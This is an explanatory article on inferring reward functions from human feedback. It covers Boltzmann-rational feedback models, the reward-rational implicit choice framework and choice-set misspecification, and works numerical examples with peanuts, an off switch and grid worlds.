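# Misspecified models of how human feedback is generated in reward inference

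## Inferring rewards from what people do and say

Reward inference is the problem of working out from a person's behaviour what they want a machine to do. That behaviour might be a demonstration, a correction, an instruction or a choice between two video clips. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step of a task. A system can then use reinforcement learning to search for behaviour that maximises the total of those numbers. Researchers usually use the term inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence consists of demonstrations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback when it consists of people's judgements of a system's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the latter from early work on simulated robots and games to the training of language models.

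Inferring rewards from feedback requires an assumption about how the feedback was produced. To learn what someone wants from a choice they made, an observer needs some idea of what the options were and how carefully the person chose among them. The feedback model is this assumption written as the probability of each piece of feedback given a reward function. If the feedback model is wrong, the inferred reward may also be wrong, either slightly or completely.

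### Why not write the reward down?

The alternative is for an engineer to write the reward function by hand. This is easy enough for a game, where winning can count as +1 and losing as −1, but harder for driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note that a driving reward has to combine progress, collisions, fuel, the law, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone nearby into a single number. They found no research on how to measure whether one such function serves the people concerned better than another. In 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

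Simple tasks are not much safer. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a tiny world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent cannot eat while thirsty, and the aim is to keep it fed for as many steps as possible. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy departed from the task. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty gets at least as much reward as being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. The experts tended to treat each number as a grade for a situation, whereas the learning algorithm adds the numbers up over time.

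Language models can now write and revise reward code, often better than people do, but poorly specified rewards persist. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), which compares such methods, also examined the rewards that come with standard benchmarks. It reports that on two tasks, walking and crawling, a simulated humanoid can earn most of the reward without moving as a person would, for instance by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. The researchers scripted these two behaviours by hand, so the fault lies in the reward rather than the learning algorithm. In another task, a simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

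One response is to treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted rather than a complete definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and who never thinks of lava. It proposes that the robot should use the reward to infer what the engineer wanted in the settings the engineer had in mind, and stay cautious elsewhere. Other evidence can also show what people want, and some of it is much easier for them to give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious reward function, from about an hour of human comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. The people comparing clips had to recognise a good backflip, but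 did not have to perform or define one.

### A board of nine squares

A small example introduces some basic terms. A robot starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid of squares, with a charger in the bottom right. The square it occupies is its *state*. Its *actions* are steps up, down, left and right, and a step into the edge of the grid leaves it where it was. Every step earns a *reward* of −1 until the robot reaches the charger, where the task ends.

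A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as the one produced by going right, right, down, down. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the middle two steps. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, which is −4 in this example. Researchers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the future by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the same four steps have a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44. The remaining numbers for the board assume γ = 1, which means no discounting.

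A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest expected return from every state. On this board, that means moving only right or down, and never into the edge. The *state value* of a square under a policy is the expected return from that square onwards. Under an optimal policy, the starting corner has a value of −4 and the centre −2, because they are four and two steps from the charger.

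An *action value* is the expected return from taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards. From the centre, a step to the right costs 1 and leaves the robot one step from the charger, so its value is −2. A step to the left costs 1 and leaves the robot three steps away, so its value is −4. The *optimal advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, both under an optimal policy:

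A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here s is the state, a is the action, Q\* is the optimal action value and V\* is the optimal state value. From the centre, the step right has an advantage of 0 and the step left has an advantage of −2. No action can do better than the best one available, so the optimal advantage is never positive, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in their definitions in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

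### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour. Reward inference starts from behaviour and looks for a reward, and the natural tool for that is Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before any evidence comes in, and treat each of an expert's actions as evidence that updates it. For a choice c and a reward function r,

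P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / P(c)

The result is the posterior, which gives the probability of each reward function after the choice is observed. Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole distribution because behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the best action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the behaviour. They prove that if the robot only needs to act well, it can minimise expected loss by averaging the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and planning for that average.

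Everything now hangs on P(c | r), which is the feedback model. One could assume that people always choose the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward for good. The usual assumption is softer. Under the *Boltzmann rule*, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its score times a number β:

P(c | r) = exp(β · score(c)) / Σ exp(β · score(c′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options c′ that the person could have chosen. When there are only two options the formula simplifies to the *logistic rule*, in which the probability of choosing the first depends only on the gap between the scores:

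P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (score of first − score of second)))

β stands for the person's reliability. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person with β = 0 as acting at random and one with infinite β as acting perfectly. If one of two options scores 1 more than the other, the person picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.73 when β is 1, 0.88 when β is 2 and 0.99 when β is 5.

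The definition of the score depends on the type of feedback. For a single action, it is commonly the action value. A person steering the robot from the centre of the board with β = 1 would then go right or down with probability 0.44 each, and left or up with probability 0.06 each. For a comparison of two clips, Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards within each clip. They also assumed that 10% of answers are random. Under the plain logistic rule, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference between the two sums grows, but people still make occasional careless errors.

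Adding the same amount to every option's score in the formula does not change its predictions, so choices cannot reveal where the zero of the reward scale lies. Because β only multiplies the scores, doubling every reward and halving β also gives exactly the same predictions. This is why Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave β out and let the size of the learned reward take its place.

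Computing the full posterior is infeasible for a large neural network, so the practical alternative is *maximum likelihood*, which finds the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. In code, this usually means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which sums the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice the person made. A choice given probability 0.88 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one given 0.12 adds 2.12. Maximum likelihood discards the uncertainty about the reward but still relies on the feedback model, so it inherits any error in that model.

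The Boltzmann rule is also the core of the general model of feedback that Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). Recent papers still use the rule, including *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

### One packet of peanuts

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper in a supermarket that stocks two packets of peanuts, one in flashy wrapping and one in plain. The shopper buys the flashy one. The numbers below are added for illustration. Suppose a household robot is considering two reward functions. The first gives the flashy packet a reward of 1 and the plain one 0, and the second swaps these values. The robot initially assigns each function a probability of 0.5 and assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 2.

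If the first reward function is right, the probability of the purchase is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. If the second is right, it is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²), or 0.12. By Bayes' rule the first hypothesis now has probability

0.5 · 0.88 / (0.5 · 0.88 + 0.5 · 0.12) = 0.88

This reasoning is sound if the shopper saw both packets. If the shopper never saw the plain packet, there was only one option, and the denominator of the Boltzmann rule has only one term. The probability of buying the flashy packet is then e² / e² = 1 under the first hypothesis and e⁰ / e⁰ = 1 under the second. The purchase was certain under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence either way, and the robot's belief should have stayed at 0.5. The robot's error was to include the plain packet among the shopper's options; its arithmetic and its record of the purchase were correct.

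This is *misspecification*, a difference between the assumed feedback model and the process that produced the feedback. In Skalse and Abate's formal definition, g is the function that turns the true reward into observed behaviour, f is the function that the learner assumes, and the model is misspecified whenever f ≠ g. A misspecified model may or may not cause harm. For example, a shopper who saw only the flashy packet may happen to love flashy wrapping, and then the robot's conclusion is true even though the shopper's choice was no evidence for it.

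Every practical feedback model is misspecified to some degree, since an exact one would require a complete account of how people make decisions. It therefore matters whether a small error in the feedback model produces only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are robust to some errors but extremely sensitive to others. For example, getting the person's discount factor slightly wrong can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

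More data would correct the robot if the shopper had seen both packets and preferred the plain one, because most later purchases would then be of the plain packet. But a shopper who keeps overlooking the plain packet keeps buying the flashy one, and after five such purchases the robot's belief in the first hypothesis is 0.99995. Unlike a shortage of data, which leaves a learner unsure, misspecification can make it more confident in a wrong answer with every observation. The error may not show up as a poor fit, because a learner that is free to widen the gap between the two rewards can fit an unbroken run of flashy purchases arbitrarily closely.

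Even with a correct feedback model and unlimited data, some uncertainty about the reward remains. On the board of nine squares, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of −2 per step have the same optimal policies, so the robot cannot distinguish them by observing optimal behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability and show that, under the standard models, it is harmless as long as the robot uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. When the remaining uncertainty does matter, the robot can ask the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that finds which features of a task the person's teaching left underspecified and asks comparison questions about them. A question would also help in the peanuts example if it presented both packets to the shopper, because the robot would then know what the options were.

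Reward inference can also fail because the robot's list of candidate reward functions omits the right one. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, while the robot's candidate rewards contain no term for distance to the table. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidates, so the robot cannot infer the right reward. They call this misspecification of the objective space, and it can occur even when the feedback model describes the person perfectly. They propose inferring β along with the reward. If the push looks improbable under every candidate, the estimate of β falls, and the robot learns less from the push. They concede that this can miss the problem when a wrong candidate happens to explain the push fairly well. Similarly, the peanut shopper may have cared only about salt, which neither of the robot's two hypotheses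 involves.

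## Feedback as a choice: the reward-rational implicit choice model

The peanut shopper chose between packets, so it was clear what kind of thing the options were. Other feedback is harder to read as a choice. Someone who shoves a robot's arm, tells it to keep out of the water or switches it off has shown a preference, but it isn't obvious what they preferred or what the alternatives were. A shove also has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues handle all these cases with one model, *reward-rational implicit choice* (RRiC). It treats a piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, links each option to some behaviour of the robot, and assumes that people tend to choose the options whose behaviour earns more reward. The choice is implicit when nobody lists the options, as when a person reaches for the off switch.

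### The parts of the model

The *choice set*, C, contains everything the person could have done, including what they did. The *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to a robot trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The model needs ψ because rewards are assigned to what the robot does, so a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has no reward until ψ maps it to trajectories.

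The rest is the Boltzmann rule. If r(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory ξ, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c′))])

E is the average over the trajectories that ψ assigns to an option, and it can be omitted when there is only one trajectory. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the reward, as in the peanut example.

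As β grows towards infinity, only the best options keep any probability. The choice of c then amounts to a set of inequalities, one for each alternative:

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent on a rug and whether the robot reaches its goal. Each inequality then divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the robot keeps the weights on one side. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can cross a rug or go round it. If a person compares two trajectories that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out weights that favour the rug, but it doesn't learn how much reaching the goal matters. A demonstration of the route round the rug gives the robot more information, because the person could also have demonstrated trajectories that never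 reach the goal.

### Where the exponential comes from

Jeon and colleagues justify making an option's probability grow exponentially with its reward by starting from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for something good enough. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, because any other would build in an assumption the observer has no evidence for.

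In symbols, the problem is to find the probabilities p(c) that maximise the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c). They must add up to 1, and the average reward Σ p(c) · r(ψ(c)) must equal the maximum minus ε. With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, α and β, setting the derivative for each p(c) to zero gives

−log p(c) − 1 + α + β · r(ψ(c)) = 0

So log p(c) is a constant plus β times the reward, and p(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), which is the Boltzmann rule. The shortfall ε determines β, which goes to infinity as ε approaches zero. β is 0 when ε equals the shortfall of someone choosing at random, and negative for people who do worse than random.

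A shopper choosing between packets worth 1 and 0 with β = 2 gets, on average, 0.12 less than the value of the best packet. If the shop adds another packet worth 0, β must be about 2.7 to keep the average shortfall the same. So a person can be equally careful with two kinds of feedback, as measured by average shortfall, even though modeling them requires a different β for each.

The derivation gives an observer a reason to assume no more than the average, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. A shopper who always overlooks one packet also has an average shortfall, yet an observer who knew about the oversight would have no reason to pick the most spread-out pattern.

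### What each kind of feedback stands for

Jeon and colleagues work through the kinds of feedback that earlier researchers had used. The table gives their choice set and grounding for each.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every displacement the person could have pushed the robot through | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
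| Improvement | The robot's trajectory and the person's improved version | Itself |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Press: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Nothing: the robot's whole trajectory |
| Language | Every instruction that suits the task | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, equally likely |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | The trajectories the robot takes in its training environment under that reward |
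| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person expected it to do |
| Initial state of the world | Every state the world might have been in | All past human trajectories that end in that state, equally likely |

A physical correction moves the robot's arm at one moment, so the grounding has to specify what the push implies for the rest of the motion. Jeon and colleagues look for the trajectory closest to the original that keeps the same start and end but passes through the new position. If closeness were ordinary distance, only the one point would move, so they use a measure that ties neighbouring moments together and spreads the change along the motion. How far it spreads depends on the measure, which is chosen by the engineer rather than the person who pushed.

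The initial state is the oddest entry because nobody needs to be communicating. If a robot finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path, it can infer that people have probably been walking round the carpet and that it should too.

### The off switch worked through

A robot on the board of nine squares plans to reach the charger by going right twice and then down twice. This time there is a rug in the top right corner, and the person switches the robot off after its first step. Suppose two candidate reward functions both give 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for ordinary steps, but one also subtracts 3 for stepping on the rug.

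Pressing the switch stands for one step right followed by standing still, which earns 0 under both candidates. Doing nothing stands for the full trajectory, which earns 1 if the rug is harmless and −2 if it matters. With β = 1,

P(off | rug harmless) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27

P(off | rug matters) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 0.88

If the robot initially gave each candidate a probability of 0.5, it now assigns probability 0.77 to the rug mattering. If the person had done nothing, the probability that the rug is harmless would have risen to 0.86, because this model counts inaction as feedback, provided the person could have pressed the switch. A reward function that penalised the square below the rug would explain the press just as well, so the press does not identify the rug as the problem.

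*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models the same button differently. It lets the person choose any stopping time and grounds that choice to the trajectory up to that point, with nothing afterwards. This can reverse the model's prediction. For example, suppose the robot has ten steps on the original board, where each step gives a reward of −1 until it reaches the charger. If a robot that is stopped after one step has to stand still for the other nine, stopping gives a total reward of −10 and finishing gives −4, so a sensible person leaves the robot alone. If the trajectory ends at the stop, stopping gives −1 and finishing still gives −4, so the model predicts that people who want the robot to charge will tend to switch it off.

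In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) model the chance of a stop at each moment instead of a choice between two options. That chance rises with the robot's accumulated shortfall from optimal actions, and recent mistakes can count for more than old ones. A separate parameter sets how unforgiving the person is.

### An instruction about water

The role of the choice set is clearest in language. As Jeon and colleagues point out, a robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water". But people who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

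Suppose the robot can stay put, take a dry path to a goal or wade to it. One candidate reward function gives 1 for staying put and 0 otherwise, and the other gives 1 for the dry path and 0 otherwise. The person can choose among three instructions:

- "Stay where you are" stands for staying put.
- "Do not go into the water" stands for staying put or the dry path, with probability 0.5 each.
- "Go to the goal" stands for the dry path or wading, with probability 0.5 each.

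The instruction about water has an average reward of 0.5 under both candidates, so by itself it does not favour either. The alternatives break the tie. If the person wants the robot to stay put, the three instructions have average rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the person wants it to take the dry path, they have 0, 0.5 and 0.5. With β = 2, the probability of hearing the instruction about water is

e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.24 if the person wants it to stay put

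e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e¹) = 0.42 if the person wants the dry path

Starting from even odds, the robot now assigns a probability of 0.63 to the person wanting the dry path. Linguists call this inference pragmatic reasoning. Jeon and colleagues note that their treatment of language is equivalent to a standard model of it, the rational speech acts model. The result depends heavily on the list of instructions. Without "Stay where you are", the same calculation gives the dry path a probability of 0.41.

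### Combining kinds of feedback and choosing among them

A robot might receive demonstrations during training, corrections once it is in use and then a press of the off switch. If these pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their joint probability is the product of their Boltzmann probabilities, each with its own choice set, grounding and β.

Jeon and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A written reward that worked in two training environments eliminated many of them, but some of those that remained still produced bad trajectories in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison were added, every remaining candidate produced the right trajectory in all four environments. The feedback came from a known reward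 and contained no mistakes, so the demonstration shows how constraints accumulate but does not test how well real people would supply them.

A robot can also use the model to request the type of feedback that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In eight simulated grid worlds, four for teaching and four for testing, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, and comparisons were best later. Mixing the two gave a lower performance loss than demonstrations alone and took fewer queries than comparisons alone. Researchers on some earlier projects had chosen that order by hand.

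This experiment used the inequalities implied by perfect rationality, and the advice does not hold for everyone. Ghosal and colleagues calculated how informative each type of feedback is at different values of β. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated person was highly rational, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was very noisy, even with the same β for both. Someone who gives a demonstration by choosing almost at random from a huge set of trajectories will usually pick one that reveals little about the reward. For a comparison, the robot can choose a pair of trajectories for which either answer is useful.

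*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also works in the error-free limit, and finds that the amount of data determines which type of feedback narrows down the reward most. Demonstrations do so with five queries of each type, because each one implies many inequalities. Comparisons overtake them when queries are unlimited, because they can rank trajectories that no good demonstrator would produce.

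### The choice of feedback type as evidence

A person who can either correct a robot or switch it off reveals something by choosing one over the other. Jeon and colleagues call this *meta-choice* and apply their model to it a second time. The options are now the types of feedback, and each stands for the distribution of trajectories that would result if the person used it:

P(type i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ · E[r(ψ₀(i))])

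Here ψ₀(i) is that distribution, and β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the best type. The person then chooses within that type by the ordinary rule.

A simulation tested this with a person who could correct a robot or switch it off as it headed for a goal near lava. In one layout, every available correction took the robot through the lava, so the better choice was to switch it off. A robot that ignored the rejected corrections learned only that stopping was better than carrying on. A robot that took them into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person made a correction although the off switch was available, and the second robot learned from this how much the goal mattered. The advantage of considering meta-choice, the person's choice of feedback type, was zero when that choice was random (β₀ = 0) and grew as β₀ increased.

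Most of the harm from giving the robot the wrong β₀ came from assuming a considered choice when the simulated person had picked the feedback type at random. If the person was at least moderately good at choosing, errors in β₀ distorted the robot's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend leaving meta-choice out of the robot's model for people who seem poor at it.

Real people also choose a type of feedback for reasons unrelated to the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that people usually prefer to re-rank a robot's proposals when there are many possible actions, and to make small improvements to its trajectory when the task is complex. Physical effort also affects the choice. Jeon and colleagues say the model could include effort, but their experiments leave it out, so the experiments may overstate what a robot could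 learn from a tired person who presses the nearest button.

### How general is the model?

Jeon and colleagues claim that many, but not all, kinds of feedback fit their model, and they had to alter some earlier methods to make them fit. The original method for learning from the initial state added up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to that state. The RRiC version averages the rewards of those histories and then takes the exponential, which can give a very different answer. For example, with β = 1 and two histories with rewards of 4 and 0, the sum of the exponentials is e⁴ + e⁰ ≈ 55.6, while the exponential of the average is e² ≈ 7.4.

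Demonstrations also need an adjustment. Ghosal and colleagues observe that a person cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens, so they model a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, scored by a version of the action value. Jeon and colleagues mention a similar variant, but it changes the score as well as the options, since an action value includes future reward.

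Ratings are even harder to fit into the model. If a person gives a trajectory 7 out of 10, the choice set is presumably the numbers from 1 to 10, but it is hard to say which trajectory a 7 stands for. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, discuss all six of their feedback types in terms of RRiC, yet they train on ratings by ordinary regression, fitting the predicted reward to the number given. Baur and colleagues treat a rating as showing that the person's noisy impression of the return fell between two cut-off points.

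The standard account treats a correction as a choice among possible pushes and omits its timing. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. A model trained on the assumption that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until someone steps in predicted the moment of intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds. A model trained on the corrections themselves had an error of 1.18 seconds, although it did particularly well at inferring the person's goal. The timing of a correction therefore carries information that the choice of push does not.

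Corrections do not reliably improve on the robot's action either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The comparison used reference values for the tasks, which may differ slightly from what some of these people wanted. Even so, it would be risky for a method to treat every correction as an inequality that ranks the person's action above the robot's.

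A more basic reason for caution about the model's generality is that a researcher who can freely choose the options and the grounding can describe almost any feedback as a reward-rational choice. The rival models of the off switch show how much depends on those decisions. RRiC therefore makes more sense as a template for writing feedback models than as a theory of human behaviour that an experiment could refute.

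Recent researchers have mostly kept RRiC's idea that a single reward lies behind all of a person's feedback, but they are less committed to the idea that all feedback is a choice. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of six types of feedback and averaged the predictions. This matched the best single type on one simulated walking task and gave little or no improvement on another. Baur and colleagues credit RRiC with a common interpretation of feedback but say it does not by itself provide a scalable method. They give each type its own probability model and train one neural network to infer the shared reward.

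They also tested what happens when the noise in one type of feedback differs from what the model assumes. In two grid worlds, the combined system kept at least 90% of its performance when the mismatch was in comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it was in demonstrations. Mixing feedback types therefore gives some protection against a wrong feedback model, but not when the error affects the most influential type. Both studies used simulated feedback.

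*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the template's single β with a separate one for each feature. People comparing two trajectories may attend closely to the distance from a stove but ignore the distance from a bystander, and a single level of reliability cannot represent that difference.

### Four places for an error

A feedback model of this kind can be wrong about the options, the grounding, the degree of rationality or the score that the person maximises. In the formula, these are C, ψ, β and the total reward in the exponent. The off switch can illustrate all four:

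- *Options:* the person was in another room and could not have pressed the switch.
- *Grounding:* the person pressed it because they thought the robot was about to turn left, when it was going to turn right.
- *Rationality:* the person presses the wrong button more often than β allows for.
- *Score:* the person was judging how poor the robot's decisions were, or where they would lead, and not the reward it was collecting.

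Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may infer a worse reward if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. An implicit choice set is useful because it lets a robot learn from alternatives that nobody could list in full, but nobody observes the set, so the robot may guess it wrongly. They add that a robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

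Errors in the grounding can be just as hard to spot. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, starts from the fact that people must decide whether to step in before they see what the robot does. If they leave it alone, they have accepted the trajectory they expected, which may differ from the one the robot follows. Someone who lets a robot reach past a glass jar may have thought it would miss the jar.

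Punishment is the clearest case. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step, the trainers gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two runs, some dogs walked through the green squares, some took a long detour round them and some took the shortest safe route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. Their first step was the same, but the average feedback for it was +9.8 for dogs that had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 for dogs that had already been taking the detour and −10.8 for dogs that had been taking the shortest safe route.

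A robot that treated these numbers as literal rewards could draw a dangerous conclusion. Suppose it has received −10.8 for the detour and has never tried the green squares, so they still count as 0. Crossing them would then look better than going round. Under RRiC, the punishment stands for the trajectory the person expected. The robot correctly learns that the shortest safe route is better than the detour, and it learns nothing about the green squares.

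Praise can also mislead a robot that takes it literally. If a person praises every step towards a charger and ignores steps away from it, the robot can collect more praise by going back and forth than by reaching the charger. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such loops led to unintended behaviour.

The RRiC reading also has a weakness, because the robot does not observe what the person expected. A trainer who praises a dog for taking the detour, after watching it cross the green squares twice, means that the detour is better than crossing the squares. If the robot assumes that the trainer expected the shortest safe route, it will wrongly conclude that the detour is better than that route.

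The reading does not fully match the experiment either. Trainers whose dogs had already taken the detour twice had good reason to expect it again. If they did, reward and punishment would stand for the same trajectory, and the model would predict equal numbers of each. Yet these trainers gave the most negative feedback on average. Perhaps they hoped the dog would improve by the third run, or judged it against the behaviour they wanted rather than its past behaviour.

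## When the robot is wrong about the options a person had

A robot can have the right grounding and the right β and still misread someone if it is wrong about what else they could have done. In the Boltzmann rule, the assumed options appear only in the denominator, so a mistake there doesn't change the chosen option's score, but it does change the alternatives the robot compares it with. Freedman and colleagues, who devised the peanut example, divided such mistakes into classes and tested how much each class harms reward inference.

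### Two choice sets and five classes

Choice set misspecification is any difference between the options a person really had (the human's choice set, C_H) and the options the robot believes they had (the robot's choice set, C_R). C_R need not match what the robot itself can do. The person chooses from C_H, but the robot applies Bayes' rule as if they had chosen from C_R. A trajectory may be missing from C_H because the person's joystick cannot produce it or because they never thought of it.

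The robot can detect its mistake if the person does something outside C_R, because it considered that choice impossible under every reward function. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot revert to a safe default. They set this easy case aside and study cases in which the person's choice also belongs to C_R, so the choice doesn't reveal the mistake.

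Their classification uses a letter and a digit. The letter is A if both sets contain the option with the highest true reward across the two sets, and B if only the robot's set does. The digit is 1 if C_R lies inside C_H, 2 if C_R contains C_H, and 3 if the sets overlap but each has something the other lacks. The illustrative examples below involve a person guiding a robot arm.

| Class | The robot's mistake | Did the person have the best option? | Example |
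|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out options the person had | Yes | The robot overlooks some detours the person could have shown |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | The robot adds detours the person never thought of |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | The robot overlooks some detours and adds others |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | The robot adds a smooth motion that the joystick cannot produce |
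| B3 | Does both | No | The robot adds the smooth motion and overlooks the clumsiest ones |

B1 is impossible because, if C_R is a subset of C_H, it cannot contain an option the person lacked. The table also omits the case where only the person had the best option, since they would choose it and the robot would notice that its C_R was wrong. That reasoning assumes the person always chooses the best option. Someone with β = 1 who chooses among options worth 2, 0 and −1 takes the best one with probability 0.84. If the robot had left that option out of C_R, it would miss its mistake the other 16% of the time.

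The robot usually cannot tell which class it is in, because the same purchase can occur in both. When a shopper sees only the flashy peanuts and buys them, the robot is in A2 if the shopper would have bought them even after seeing the plain packet, and in B2 if the shopper would have preferred the plain packet.

### A reversal worked by hand

Suppose three options are worth 2, 0 and −1 under the true reward. The robot considers both this reward and its negative, under which the options are worth −2, 0 and 1. It gives the two hypotheses equal probability and assumes β = 1. The person can choose only between the options worth 0 and −1 under the true reward, and picks the better one.

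If the robot knows this, it calculates

P(choice | truth) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.73

P(choice | rival) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27

and its belief in the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The table repeats the calculation for two wrong sets, naming each option by its true value.

| Options the robot assumes | P(choice given truth) | P(choice given rival) | Belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1 (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
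| 2, 0 and −1 (B2) | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 2 and 0 (B3) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With all three options in the set, the robot thinks the person passed up something better under either hypothesis. They gave up 2 under the true hypothesis but only 1 under the rival, so the choice is a smaller mistake under the rival. With only 2 and 0 in the set, the choice is the worst available under the true hypothesis and the best under the rival, so the robot becomes fairly sure of the opposite of what the person wants. As with the peanuts, repetition strengthens the error. After five such choices, the robot gives the true hypothesis a probability of 0.016 in the B2 case and 0.00005 in the B3 case, compared with 0.993 when it has the correct set.

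The chosen option is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so the numerators are equal and the robot learns only from the denominators. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, prove that a robot can safely ignore the denominator when it is the same for every candidate reward, which is rarely so in practice. In their example, a person shows a robot the angle at which to hold a cup. If the robot ignores the denominator and assumes a nearly perfect teacher, it always learns to hold the cup vertically, even if the person wants it horizontal. Their paper is about computing the denominator for a known set of trajectories, and more accurate computation would not help a robot that has the wrong set.

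### What the errors cost in grid worlds

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from each class of misspecification in four simulated worlds, all 20-by-20 grids. The robot starts in the upper left corner and can step in eight directions. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal in the lower right corner, or after 35 steps. The reward has one weight for the amount of lava on a square, one for the goal and one for each step taken. The robot knows the goal's weight and starts with a uniform belief over the other two. The true weights are among its candidates, so any error comes from elsewhere in the model.

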